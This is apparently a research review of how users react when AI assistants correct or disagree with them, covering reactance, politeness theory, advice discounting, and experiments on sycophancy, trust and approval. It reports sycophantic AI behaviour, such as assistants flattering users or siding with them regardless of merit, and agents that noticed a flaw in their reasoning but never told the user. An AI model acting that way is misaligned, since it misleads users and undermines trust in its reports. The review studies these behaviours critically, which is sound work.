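# How users respond when an AI points out their mistakes

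## What counts as pushback and how reactions to it are measured

Some requests to AI assistants rest on a mistake. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives an invented example. A user who is tired of missing promotions asks for a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. The user had earlier told the assistant that saving for a home and keeping a steady income were priorities. OpenAI wants the assistant to hold off on the letter, point out that quitting without another income could delay the down payment, and suggest alternatives. The document classes a reply that simply supplies a polished letter as a violation.

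The user might then reconsider, or they might feel lectured, insist on the letter and think less of the assistant afterwards. In this report, *pushback* is an assistant's statement that a user's claim, plan or work is wrong or doubtful. A *correction* is pushback that also gives what the assistant believes is the right answer. For example, "That total looks off" is pushback without a correction, while "the total is 412, not 421" is a correction. *Stated confidence* is how certain the assistant says it is, or sounds, in either case.

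Pushback can itself be mistaken. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents (assistants that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools) by adding a plausible but wrong suggestion to the user's request. Its classification of failures includes "misguided pushback", in which an agent resists the suggestion but misses its real flaw and offers something equally unhelpful. Agents also commonly failed by staying silent. In simulated customer-service conversations, three Gemini models noted the problem in 92% of runs on average, in the reasoning text they wrote before replying. In 23% to 34% of those runs, depending on the model, the agent never told the user.

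Those conversations cannot show how people react to an objection, because the customer was a language model instructed to accept the agent's guidance if the agent pushed back. Pushback may be rare in live conversations, so experimenters who want to study disagreement usually have to arrange it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with either a chatbot or another person. Outright challenges to the participant's intentions appeared in none of the chatbot conversations and in 3% of the human ones.

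### Facts, plans and opinions

Some pushback concerns a factual claim that a third party could check. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user says that the Earth is flat, and the assistant replies that this contradicts the scientific consensus. If the user just repeats the claim, the assistant keeps its position and stops arguing. Because the correct answer is known in such cases, a researcher can mark both the objection and the user's final belief as right or wrong.

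Plans and pieces of work are only partly checkable. When a user asks for comments on a haiku that departs from the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern, OpenAI wants the assistant to mention the departure. Anyone can count the syllables, but whether the departure makes the poem worse is a matter of taste. Plans also depend on things the user knows and the assistant doesn't. For example, a user who plans to resign may already have another job offer. And because the user made the plan or the poem, criticism of it may feel more personal.

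Opinions and personal judgements have no correct answer to check against. Participants in the donation experiment decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. If a conversation raised someone's donation from £20 to £50, that would show that the conversation influenced them, but not that they had corrected a mistake. Maier and colleagues also argue that an advisor inclined to please has an easier time in such cases, because it can readily justify whatever the user already prefers.

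Because of these differences, a finding about one target may not hold for another. Someone told that they have misremembered a date can look it up and may be glad of the warning. If the assistant instead says their case for a four-day working week is weak, they have nothing comparable to consult and might reasonably think it has overstepped. Most experiments test disagreement about opinions, and fewer test correct objections to verifiable mistakes, so it is often unclear whether the findings apply to such mistakes.

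*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. It compared four versions of one model: an "objective" version told to judge claims on their merits, two told to agree with the user, one mildly and one more strongly, and one with no special instructions. On factual questions where a scripted user pressed for a different answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time and the most agreeable version 8.7%. Human participants gave the objective version the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, but they were discussing contested policies or getting feedback on their own emails, not asking the factual questions. The study therefore leaves open whether the same people would have minded a firm correction of a plain factual error.

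### Five outcomes

Studies of disagreement record five main outcomes, which can move independently of one another.

*Reactance* is the anger and counter-arguing that arise when a person feels their freedom to choose is threatened. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Maier and colleagues adapted a three-item scale, first written for health warnings, on which participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5. Reactance can also be looked for in behaviour. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested whether expert users who met more disagreement early on accepted less advice later, but found that acceptance fell more among those who had met less disagreement. This kind of test is indirect, because users could equally accept less advice after calmly judging it to be poor. A related concept, *face threat*, is actual or potential damage to a person's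 wish to be respected and not imposed upon. An objection can threaten face without provoking anger, and Naveed and Fain's question about how respectful the assistant was comes close to measuring face threat.

*Trust* is the user's stated belief that the assistant is reliable and well-meaning. The donation experiment measured it by having participants rate four statements on a seven-point scale, including one that the advisor was honest and another that it was competent. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), which concerns an AI that checks a human advisor, used a published trustworthiness questionnaire, a 100-point scale and a question about using the advisor again. It also asked separately about the advisor, the AI and the two as a team, which is sensible because a visible correction could lower trust in the advisor while raising trust in the AI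 that caught the error.

*Adoption* means that the user changes the answer, plan or work in the direction of the correction. In the standard set-up, a person answers alone, sees the advice and then answers again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far a numerical answer moves towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the system's. Unlike the other two measures, it includes cases where the person and the system agreed from the start, so it can be high even if nobody changes their mind.

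People's trust in an AI does not always match how often they adopt its answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust, or may trust one because it tends to agree with them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. It still persuaded them 61% of the time when it disagreed with them on the final trial, which a trust questionnaire would not have predicted.

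The *rating given* is the user's judgment of the response or the conversation. Deployed products collect it through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or by showing two responses side by side and asking which is better (a pairwise vote). Experiments tend to use satisfaction scales. Users often give these ratings before they can find out whether the advice was good.

The last outcome is the *quality of the final decision*. Researchers score accuracy before and after the advice if there is an answer key, and otherwise they need graders. In the email study, Naveed and Fain had a language model score every draft from 0 to 5 using the rubric of an English-proficiency test. They did not indicate which assistant the writer had used or whether the draft was the first or the last. Pure opinions can't be scored for quality, so a study can report only whether the opinion or the person's confidence in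 it changed.

How these outcomes should be read also depends on users' *perceived expertise*, which is how competent they believe they are at the task, whatever their measured skill. *Knowing About Knowing* measures part of the gap between perceived and actual skill by asking participants how many answers they got right and subtracting the actual number. A participant who estimates 12 but scored 8 has overestimated by four. Such a person may reject a good correction simply because they see no need for it, without any hostility to the assistant.

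### Why adoption alone misleads

A high rate of adoption is good only if the corrections are right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible outcomes for a question with one correct answer. If the user is wrong at first and the AI is right, changing the answer is correct reliance on the AI and keeping it is a missed correction. If the user is right at first and the AI is wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and changing it is over-reliance. *Appropriate reliance* means adopting corrections that are right and rejecting those that are wrong.

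In an invented example, an assistant objects to 100 of a user's answers, and 70 of the objections are right. Each right objection supplies the correct answer. The other 30 object to answers that were already correct, so the user starts with 30 correct answers. User A accepts 45 of the right corrections and 5 of the wrong ones, User B accepts 52 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones, and User C accepts all 100.

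| Invented example | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right corrections adopted (of 70) | 45 | 52 | 70 |
| Wrong corrections adopted (of 30) | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| All corrections adopted (of 100) | 50 | 70 | 100 |
| Correct answers afterwards | 70 | 64 | 70 |
| Net gain in correct answers | 40 | 34 | 40 |
| Share of right corrections adopted | 64% | 74% | 100% |
| Share of wrong corrections rejected | 83% | 40% | 0% |

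B adopts 20 more corrections than A but ends up with six fewer correct answers. A study that reported only adoption would rank B as the better user of the assistant, or the assistant as more successful with B.

User C accepts every objection and gains 40 correct answers, the same number as A, who rejects most of the wrong objections. So final accuracy also cannot distinguish a discerning user from an obedient one when the assistant is right often enough. If the assistant got worse, making 30 right objections and 70 wrong ones, C would lose 40 correct answers, while A, accepting and rejecting at the same rates as before, would gain about eight.

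This is why researchers report the two shares in the bottom rows of the table. *Knowing About Knowing* calculates both from cases in which the person and the system initially disagree and one of them is right. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also divides the share of right corrections adopted by the share of wrong corrections adopted. That gives about 3.9 for A, 1.2 for B and 1 for C, where 1 means no discrimination between good and bad advice. This ratio can also mislead, because a user who accepted one right correction and rejected everything else would gain only one correct answer but have an infinite ratio, since the denominator would be zero.

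The calculation also assumes that answers are either right or wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* treats multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test that way, but allows that wrong advice can improve a numerical estimate. If the true figure is 100, a user who moves from 60 to the assistant's mistaken 90 gets closer to it. Flawed advice can often improve plans and drafts too, which makes over-reliance harder to identify in them.

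### Sycophancy and the data behind it

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or praising a user when correction or doubt was called for. A well-known case is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT. *SpecEval* (2025) says the update made the model excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's published rules prohibit sycophancy.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not necessarily sycophantic, but measures of sycophancy do not always distinguish the two. The donation experiment measured perceived sycophancy by asking participants whether the advice matched their initial opinion and whether the advisor reassured them that their plan was good. Chatbots scored higher than human advisors. However, there was no correct amount to donate, so these ratings show how agreeable the advisor seemed but cannot establish that it should have objected.

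Users' reactions also affect how assistants are trained. Developers collect *preference data*, records of which response a person chose from several. They use these records to train a *reward model*, a separate model that scores responses, and then use its scores to train the assistant. If people tend to choose the response that agrees with them, the scores can come to favour agreement too.

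## What psychological theory predicts

Some psychological and linguistic theories about disagreement and advice concern feelings, since an objection can seem to restrict a person's choices or lower their standing. Others concern information. According to these, a person may calmly reject a good correction because they can see the reasons for their own answer but not the reasons for the assistant's. The theorists mostly had human speakers in mind, so anyone who applies their work to an AI also has to decide how far people treat a machine as they would treat a person.

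### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. He assumed that people believe they are free to do or think certain things, and that they often want to regain a freedom when something threatens or removes it. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four steps: a person has a freedom, something threatens it, reactance arises, and the person tries to restore the freedom. That can mean doing what a message advised against, which psychologists call a boomerang effect, or belittling the sender. Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, but later researchers, beginning with Dillard and Shen in 2005, found ways to do so. Some have now measured it in people facing a chatbot that keeps its stance.

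In reactance theory, a freedom counts only if the person knows about it and feels able to use it. Telling someone who plans to resign tomorrow "you must not resign" threatens such a freedom, but correcting a total from 421 to 412 hardly does, because few people think of a sum as theirs to choose. The theory therefore seems to predict more resistance when an assistant objects to plans and opinions than when it corrects plain facts, unless the user feels entitled to their own view of the fact.

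Even a small threat to people's freedom can weaken their support for a view they already hold. In *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, Sensenig and Brehm (1968) told pairs of students that one of them would choose which side of an issue both would defend in an essay. In fact, every student received a note assigning her the side she already favoured. Some notes asked whether that was all right with her, while others began "I've decided". On a 31-point scale, students who got the polite note became 1.4 points more committed to their view. Those who got the blunt note and expected their partner to decide four more issues moved 4.2 points away from it. On average, they kept their original opinion but held it less strongly. Students who got the blunt note but expected no further decisions moved only 0.3 points away, and did not differ significantly from the polite group.

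The students' ratings of their partner's likeability and competence did not differ significantly between the groups, so a study that measured only trust might have missed the effect. But the experiment had about 30 women in each group and covered one issue (federal aid to church-run schools), so it could also have missed a modest fall in the ratings.

Sensenig and Brehm argue that reactance rarely reverses a message's influence and more often weakens it, because the message may contain persuasive information, its sender may seem expert, or the issue may not matter much to the person. A bossy correction from an assistant might therefore still persuade some users, but fewer than a less bossy one would.

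*Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015) reports that the strength of reactance depends on how important the threatened freedom is and how large the threat seems. Words such as "must" and "should" provoke more reactance than "could" and "consider". Reminding readers that they are free to decide can reduce it. The position of the threat may matter too. In experiments by Silvia, a threat at the start of a message led people to argue back and doubt the source, and their disagreement lasted. A threat at the end also produced disagreement, but it faded. Expertise may sometimes increase reactance. In another study, citizens reacted more strongly to a political reform when experts presented it than when laypeople did.

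The recipient's state of mind also matters. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which a controlling message provoked the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who felt uncertain, it provoked no more reactance than a supportive message did.

Machines can also provoke reactance. Heatherly, Baker and Canfield (2023), in *Don't touch that dial*, asked 500 Americans to imagine receiving notifications from a smart thermostat. They varied how commanding the wording was, whether the new temperature was within the person's preferred range or two degrees below it, and whether the message gave the weather conditions as a reason. Commanding language, an unwelcome temperature and the lack of a reason all increased reactance. When the temperature was unwelcome, giving the weather reduced reactance and made people more willing to accept the change. Explaining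 an objection may therefore help AI assistants too, but these participants were reporting what they would do with an imaginary device, and the thermostat was not correcting a mistake.

### Face

A correction can hurt even when it doesn't restrict anyone's freedom. In *Universals in language usage* (1978), later republished as the book *Politeness* (1987), Brown and Levinson found strong parallels in how speakers of three unrelated languages make their words polite. They explained these parallels using "face", an idea they took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. HEC Paris' *Supports politeness and face saving* (2023) defines positive face as the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face as the wish to be independent and free from imposition.

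In politeness theory, telling a user that their haiku breaks the traditional form threatens positive face, the desire for approval. Telling them not to resign also threatens negative face, the desire to act freely, and here the theory overlaps with Brehm's reactance theory. Reactance theory has no real equivalent of positive face, so politeness theory adds a reason to expect that even a correction of simple arithmetic could sting.

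Politeness theory treats the seriousness of a threat to face as the sum of three things: the social distance between speaker and hearer, the hearer's power over the speaker, and how much of an imposition the act is in their culture. A manager can therefore correct a junior employee more bluntly than the employee can correct the manager. An AI assistant that works for the user resembles the employee, which suggests that users will expect it to be tactful.

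According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's account of the theory, speakers must first decide whether to perform the threatening act at all. If they go ahead, they can be blunt, friendly, deferential or indirect. Friendly strategies include seeking agreement and avoiding disagreement, if necessary with token agreement or white lies. In an assistant, these strategies amount to sycophancy, even if they may be good manners between people. If the assistant is indirect and only asks "have you double-checked the total?", the user may say yes and leave the error uncorrected.

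Brown and Levinson set out to explain how speakers choose their words. They did not measure whether hearers trusted the speaker less afterwards or changed their minds, so predictions about how users will react to an assistant's tact extend the theory, and experiments have to test them separately.

### Egocentric discounting

Research on advice offers a less emotional explanation. In a judge-advisor system, one person (the judge) makes the final decision and another can only offer a view. Janet Sniezek and Lyn Van Swol used this setup to study how trust and an advisor's confidence affect the use of advice. The most consistent finding in this research, according to *Seeking advice*, is that people give too little weight to other people's estimates. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this *egocentric discounting*.

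Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured it with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

One of his questions was when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student first answers 1905, sees an advisor's estimate of 1830 and settles on 1885. The weight is (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = −20 / −75, or about 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so the student's error has shrunk from 36 years to 16. Averaging the two estimates would have given 1867 or 1868, within two years of the correct date, even though the advisor's estimate was further off than the student's first answer.

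In Yaniv's first study, 30 students answered 15 such questions before and after seeing other students' estimates, with a bonus for accuracy. The average weight given to the advice was also 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it less than half the weight on average, although their advisors were about as accurate as they were. The more knowledgeable half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the less knowledgeable half gave it 0.33.

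Yaniv thinks people discount advice because they know the evidence behind their own answer but not the evidence behind the advisor's. Those who know more can recall more evidence for their first answer, so they discount advice more heavily. He doubts that pride or a wish to stay consistent can explain the results, because the students typed their answers in private, did not have to justify them and earned money for accuracy. If he is right, someone can ignore an assistant's correction without feeling angry or insulted, and the remedy is to show them the assistant's reasons.

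People also tended to give advice less weight the further it was from their first answer. In the second study, knowledgeable students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimate and 0.17 to distant advice, while less knowledgeable students showed no clear pattern. When Yaniv set the distances artificially in a third study, the weights fell with distance in both groups. This could be a problem for corrections, because when a user has made a large mistake, the right answer is far from their own. However, the students gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth, so they had some ability to recognise a better answer.

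Discounting advice had little effect on the students' accuracy. Yaniv calculated that the best weight on the advice would have averaged 0.44, but adding the missing 0.17 to the weight in every answer would have reduced errors by only 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that a habit of caution may make sense outside the laboratory, where trusting people too readily can have very serious consequences. But *Context of advice* notes that even equal weighting is a form of discounting if the advisor is more accurate than the person being advised. Someone who gives a very capable assistant's answer the same weight as their own may therefore still be making too little use of it.

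Many corrections offer no halfway point. A user estimating a date can settle on a year between 1830 and 1905, but if the answer must be either 412 or 421, writing 416 doesn't help.

### Social actor or objective machine

How much of this applies to an AI depends on what users take it to be. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people apply social habits to computers even though they know computers have no feelings. In one experiment, people who had just been taught by a computer rated it more favorably when they filled in the evaluation on that computer than when they used a different one. The view that people treat computers as *social actors* predicts that users will feel a chatbot's criticism much as they would feel a person's.

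Steindl and colleagues describe experiments by Roubroeks, Ham and Midden in which participants received energy-saving advice as text alone, text with a picture of a robot, or text with a short film of the robot. Participants reported more threat and reactance when the source seemed more capable of social behaviour. Heatherly and colleagues cite a similar result for robots that used head movements, facial expressions and tone of voice. A fluent chatbot might provoke still more reactance, but these experiments varied the source's look and manner, not its ability to hold a conversation.

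A rival view is that people assume machines are accurate and have no bias or personal motive, a rule of thumb that S. Shyam Sundar calls the "machine heuristic." On this view, users should accept a factual correction more readily from an assistant than from a colleague, and should feel less judged by it. They should also be more likely to accept the assistant's mistaken corrections.

Older forecasting research suggests that any such advantage has limits. Yaniv cites a study by Lim and O'Connor in which people combined their own forecast with a statistical one and gave their own about twice the weight. The statistical forecast therefore received roughly a third of the weight, not far from the 0.27 that Yaniv's students gave each other, although the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

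The two views may also apply to different kinds of pushback. A user might see an assistant as an impartial calculator when it checks a sum, but as an impertinent stranger when it comments on their career. A study that tests only one kind of pushback could then support either view, depending on which kind it tests.

### When losing trust is reasonable

Even a user with no feelings about being contradicted should sometimes trust an assistant less after a disagreement. Suppose a user has an 80% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly. The user doesn't know whether the assistant is a good one, which is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, which is right 60% of the time, and the two are equally likely. The assistant is just as likely to be wrong when the user is right as when the user is wrong, and it gives its answer without reasons.

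On a yes/no question, the user and the assistant disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. With a good assistant, the chance that only the user is right is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the chance that only the assistant is right is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the chance of disagreement is 0.26. With a poor assistant, these chances are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, for a total of 0.44. The table shows the results we would expect over 1,000 questions, half of them answered with each kind of assistant.

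| Number of questions | Good assistant | Poor assistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Disagreements where the user is right | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Disagreements where the assistant is right | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| All disagreements | 130 | 220 | 350 |

Of the 350 disagreements, 130 involve a good assistant, so after one disagreement the user's belief that the assistant is good should fall from 50% to about 37% (130/350). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same answer: (0.5 × 0.26) / (0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.44) = 0.13 / 0.35.

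The user is right in 200 of the 350 disagreements, so their confidence in their own answer should also fall, from 80% to about 57% (200/350). They should still keep their answer, since it is more likely right than wrong. If they knew that the assistant was good, their confidence should instead fall to about 31% (40/130), and they should switch to the assistant's answer.

A user who trusts the assistant less and rejects its correction may thus be behaving sensibly, even when the correction is right. But a user who remains 80% confident in their own answer is making a mistake, because the disagreement is also evidence against that answer.

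If the user checks the answer and finds that the assistant was right, their belief that the assistant is good should rise to 90/150, or 60%, which is higher than before they disagreed. If the assistant was wrong, that belief should fall to 40/200, or 20%. The calculation does not apply to questions of opinion that have no right answer.

By contrast, a single agreement should raise the user's belief that the assistant is good from 50% to about 57%, and five in a row should raise it to about 80%. A sycophantic assistant that repeated the user's own answers would produce the same increase if the user wrongly assumed that it had reached them independently.

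### Where the theories part

Softer wording should help if users resist corrections because of reactance or fear of losing face. If they discount corrections because they cannot see the reasons, politeness alone should make little difference, and an explanation should help more. Softer wording can also backfire if users take it for doubt. "You might want to check this" sounds less bossy than "this is wrong", but it also sounds less certain, and a rational user should give less weight to a correction the assistant seems unsure of. An experiment that changes tone and stated confidence together cannot separate their effects.

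Most of the theories predict more resistance from experts, but for different reasons. Yaniv's explanation is that experts can recall more evidence for their own view. Their self-image may also depend more on being right, and they may feel more certain, the condition under which Rosenberg and colleagues report the strongest reactance. In the yes/no example, a user who is right 95% of the time should be only about 25% confident that the assistant is good after one disagreement, while a user who is only guessing should not lose any confidence in it. These calculations use the accuracy that users believe they have, so an overconfident beginner will respond as an expert would. Good reasons should persuade a user who merely lacked them, but they may do little if an expert's pride is at stake. In that case, correcting the expert in private might work better.

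The theories' predictions differ most clearly when an AI disagrees with someone repeatedly. If people simply discount corrections, their trust need not decline, because they could give every correction the same low weight. Reactance may build up if each objection leads people to expect more, as in Sensenig and Brehm's experiment, although an earlier study by the same researchers found no significant effect of expecting further messages. Mental effort could also cause acceptance to decline, and *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tested this explanation against reactance.

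How disagreements affect a rational user's opinion of the assistant depends on how often they happen and who turns out to be right. In the yes/no example, three unchecked disagreements in a row should lower the user's belief that the assistant is good from 50% to about 17%. If the same three disagreements came alongside seven agreements, that belief should end at about 59%, because even a good assistant would disagree with this user on roughly a quarter of questions. If the user checked all three and found the assistant right each time, those disagreements alone should raise the belief to about 77%. A user who resents interference, however, might like the assistant less after each disagreement.

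## Experiments on trust and approval when an assistant disagrees

Researchers have tested whether people like an assistant less when it disagrees with them. They usually give the same language model different instructions, so that one version sides with the user and another does not, and then ask participants what they thought of the conversation. Almost all of these experiments concern opinions or personal conflicts.

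### The accuracy-approval gap

Naveed and Fain asked 200 Americans to discuss three policies with a chatbot: stronger moderation of social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each participant used one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, for all three conversations. The objective version had instructions to push back directly on poor reasoning and to change its position only when the user gave a genuine reason. The mildly agreeable version affirmed the user's view before gently raising any concerns, and the strongly agreeable version never contradicted the user. The default version had no special instructions.

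After each conversation, participants rated on a five-point scale whether the chatbot had treated their viewpoint respectfully, whether they trusted its information and reasoning, and whether they were satisfied. The table shows how much lower the objective version was rated than the others, after adjusting for the topic and for participants' initial opinion, confidence and familiarity with it. Naveed and Fain give a figure for trust only for the comparison with the default version.

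| Objective version compared with | Respect | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default version | −0.78 | −0.64 | −0.52 |
| Mildly agreeable version | −0.71 | −0.47 | – |
| Strongly agreeable version | −0.81 | −0.52 | – |

Participants rated the objective version less favourably than the default version, but still above neutral on average. On a scale where 3 is neutral and 4 means "agree", the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust. The default version averaged 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust.

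The objective version was also the most accurate when a scripted user pressed it on factual questions. Naveed and Fain call this mismatch the *accuracy-approval gap*. They point out that the gap does not mean participants knowingly preferred wrong answers.

The two agreeable versions also did not score significantly higher than the default on any of the three ratings. One reason may be that the default was already very agreeable. On a test in which users state a view about language-technology research and then ask a two-option question, it sided with the user 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the strongly agreeable one. A version that ignored the user's view would agree about 50% of the time. The default's ratings were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement.

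The objective version may have made people less sure of their opinions. Participants' confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the default, although the overall test across all four versions narrowly missed statistical significance. Opinions moved further from neutral in 19% of discussions with the objective version and in 26% to 28% of those with the others. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) similarly found, according to Naveed and Fain, that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain in political conversations.

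In a second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They then revised each email after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions. Those using the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default and 7 for the mildly agreeable version, but final quality did not differ detectably. Drafts improved by 0.34 points on a five-point scale with the objective version and 0.29 with the default. Almost two-thirds of the writers described their English writing as advanced, so many may have had little to gain from criticism. Naveed and Fain report no ratings of respect, satisfaction or trust from the email writers, so the evidence for lower approval comes entirely from the policy discussions.

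The objective version was instructed to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, while the two agreeable versions were instructed to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they did not vary tone and agreement separately, so the objective version's lower ratings could reflect its disagreement, its cooler manner or both.

### Compliments and authenticity

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied the chatbot's stance and tone separately. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars, a topic that had split opinion almost evenly in an earlier test, with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. An "adaptive" version then argued only for the participant's side, while a "consistent" version kept presenting both benefits and risks. In each group, half the participants used a chatbot that complimented them,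 with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and half used one with a neutral, professional tone.

The consistent version never told anyone that they were wrong, so its pushback was very mild. Even so, it provoked more reactance than the adaptive version. Participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how irritated or angry they felt and how much they had looked for flaws in the replies. The consistent version averaged 2.75 and the adaptive one 2.09. Both figures are low, so the typical participant was slightly annoyed at most.

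Compliments did not significantly reduce reactance, which suggests that participants minded hearing the other side even when the chatbot was nice about it. Sun and Wang did not test commanding language, which earlier research had linked to reactance, so wording may still matter.

Sun and Wang then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Participants who felt less reactance tended to rate the chatbot as more reliable and expert, and were more willing to use it again. Adapting to the user thus increased trust indirectly, by reducing reactance. Reactance did not help explain how emotionally attached participants felt to the chatbot.

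A second route was through *authenticity*, meaning how sincere the chatbot seemed. Participants said whether its replies felt artificial or insincere, and whether it was pretending in order to please them. Sun and Wang reversed the scoring of these answers, so higher scores meant greater authenticity.

| Authenticity, from 1 to 7 | Adapted to the participant | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
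| Complimentary tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the chatbot seem more authentic when its tone was neutral, but less authentic when it also paid compliments. Sun and Wang's explanation is that people readily accept one pleasant signal but become suspicious of several together. If a neutral chatbot agrees with someone, they may conclude that they have argued well. One participant who used this version doubted that it was programmed to agree and wrote, "I think I was making good points". If the chatbot also praises everything the person says, they may start to question the motive behind it. Among participants who used the version that agreed and paid compliments, 26 expressed scepticism in their written comments, and one compared it to a "yes man".

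Trust followed the same pattern. Adapting to the user was linked, through authenticity, to higher trust when the tone was neutral and to lower trust when the chatbot paid compliments. But the evidence is fairly weak. The gap between the two authenticity scores in each row of the table is less than twice its standard error, so the data support the reversal between tones better than either gap alone. Participants also reported authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire after the conversation, so the analysis can't show that one caused the other. The difference in tone was also hard to notice, as participants rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 on a seven-point scale for qualities such as warmth and friendliness, and the neutral one 4.81.

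Compliments also made the chatbot feel more like human company (4.10 against 3.56), and people who felt this tended to trust it more. Praise could therefore help a chatbot that keeps its own view but harm one that already agrees with everything.

These results suggest that users may have the most trouble spotting sycophancy when it comes without flattery. Among participants with a clear initial view, 73% kept or strengthened it after using the neutral, adaptive chatbot, the largest share for any chatbot, compared with 57% after using the neutral, consistent one. Sun and Wang treat this comparison as exploratory, and attitudes overall did not change significantly.

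### How much validation is too much

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) defines five levels of validation, from criticising the user's perspective to glorifying it. The invented replies below illustrate these levels. They respond to a user who emailed a whole team to criticise a colleague who had missed a deadline.

| Level | Invented reply |
|---|---|
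| Critical | Criticising him in front of everyone was unfair. He may have had a good reason. |
| Neutral | Missed deadlines can cause problems, and so can public criticism. |
| Affirmative | Your frustration makes sense, but a private talk might work better. |
| Sycophantic | You were right to call him out. He let everyone down. |
| Hyper-sycophantic | What courage! Your team is lucky to have someone with such high standards. |

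Yu and Rau used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write replies at each level to a set of conflicts. About 500 people read replies about personal conflicts, and about 500 others read replies about conflicts at work. They rated how sycophantic, trustworthy, competent and warm each reply seemed.

Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical level to the neutral or affirmative level, then fell as the replies became sycophantic. The fall was clearest for conflicts at work and disagreements about tasks. Participants evidently noticed the flattery, since their ratings of sycophancy increased most sharply between the affirmative and sycophantic levels.

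Perceived warmth was lowest for critical replies and generally highest for affirmative ones. In personal conflicts about relationships, however, it rose again at the hyper-sycophantic level. Yu and Rau suggest that someone in an emotional dispute may take even extravagant praise as support. People might then find an assistant warm without thinking it a good judge of the situation.

Perceived competence may have fallen because replies full of praise contained less useful analysis, rather than because people dislike flattery itself. In Sun and Wang's experiment, ten people complained that an overly agreeable chatbot had added little of substance. Yu and Rau's participants also had no personal reason to enjoy the praise, because they were reading prepared replies to someone else's problem.

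### Advice about personal conflicts

People may react differently when an assistant judges their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone who had asked a Reddit forum whether they had behaved badly. The forum's users had judged that person to be in the wrong, but the participants did not know this. They read a reply that either affirmed the person's actions or agreed with the forum.

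In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot was about as affirming as leading commercial models, and the other was much less affirming.

In the live conversations, participants who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" about the conflict on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the other version. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, take steps to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. In the two imagined scenarios, the differences were larger, at 1.6 to 2.1 points for feeling in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 points for willingness to make amends.

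Participants nevertheless thought the affirming replies were better, trusted their source more and were more inclined to return to it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the paper that covers two of the three experiments, report that people in both rated the affirming replies 9% higher for quality.

The imagined scenarios come closer than most of these experiments to testing how people respond to a correct objection. Participants rated the reply that disagreed with the user lower, even though the forum's verdict supported it. But a forum's verdict on someone's manners is less certain than a checked fact. In the live conversations, nobody independently judged who was at fault, so the affirming chatbot may sometimes have been right.

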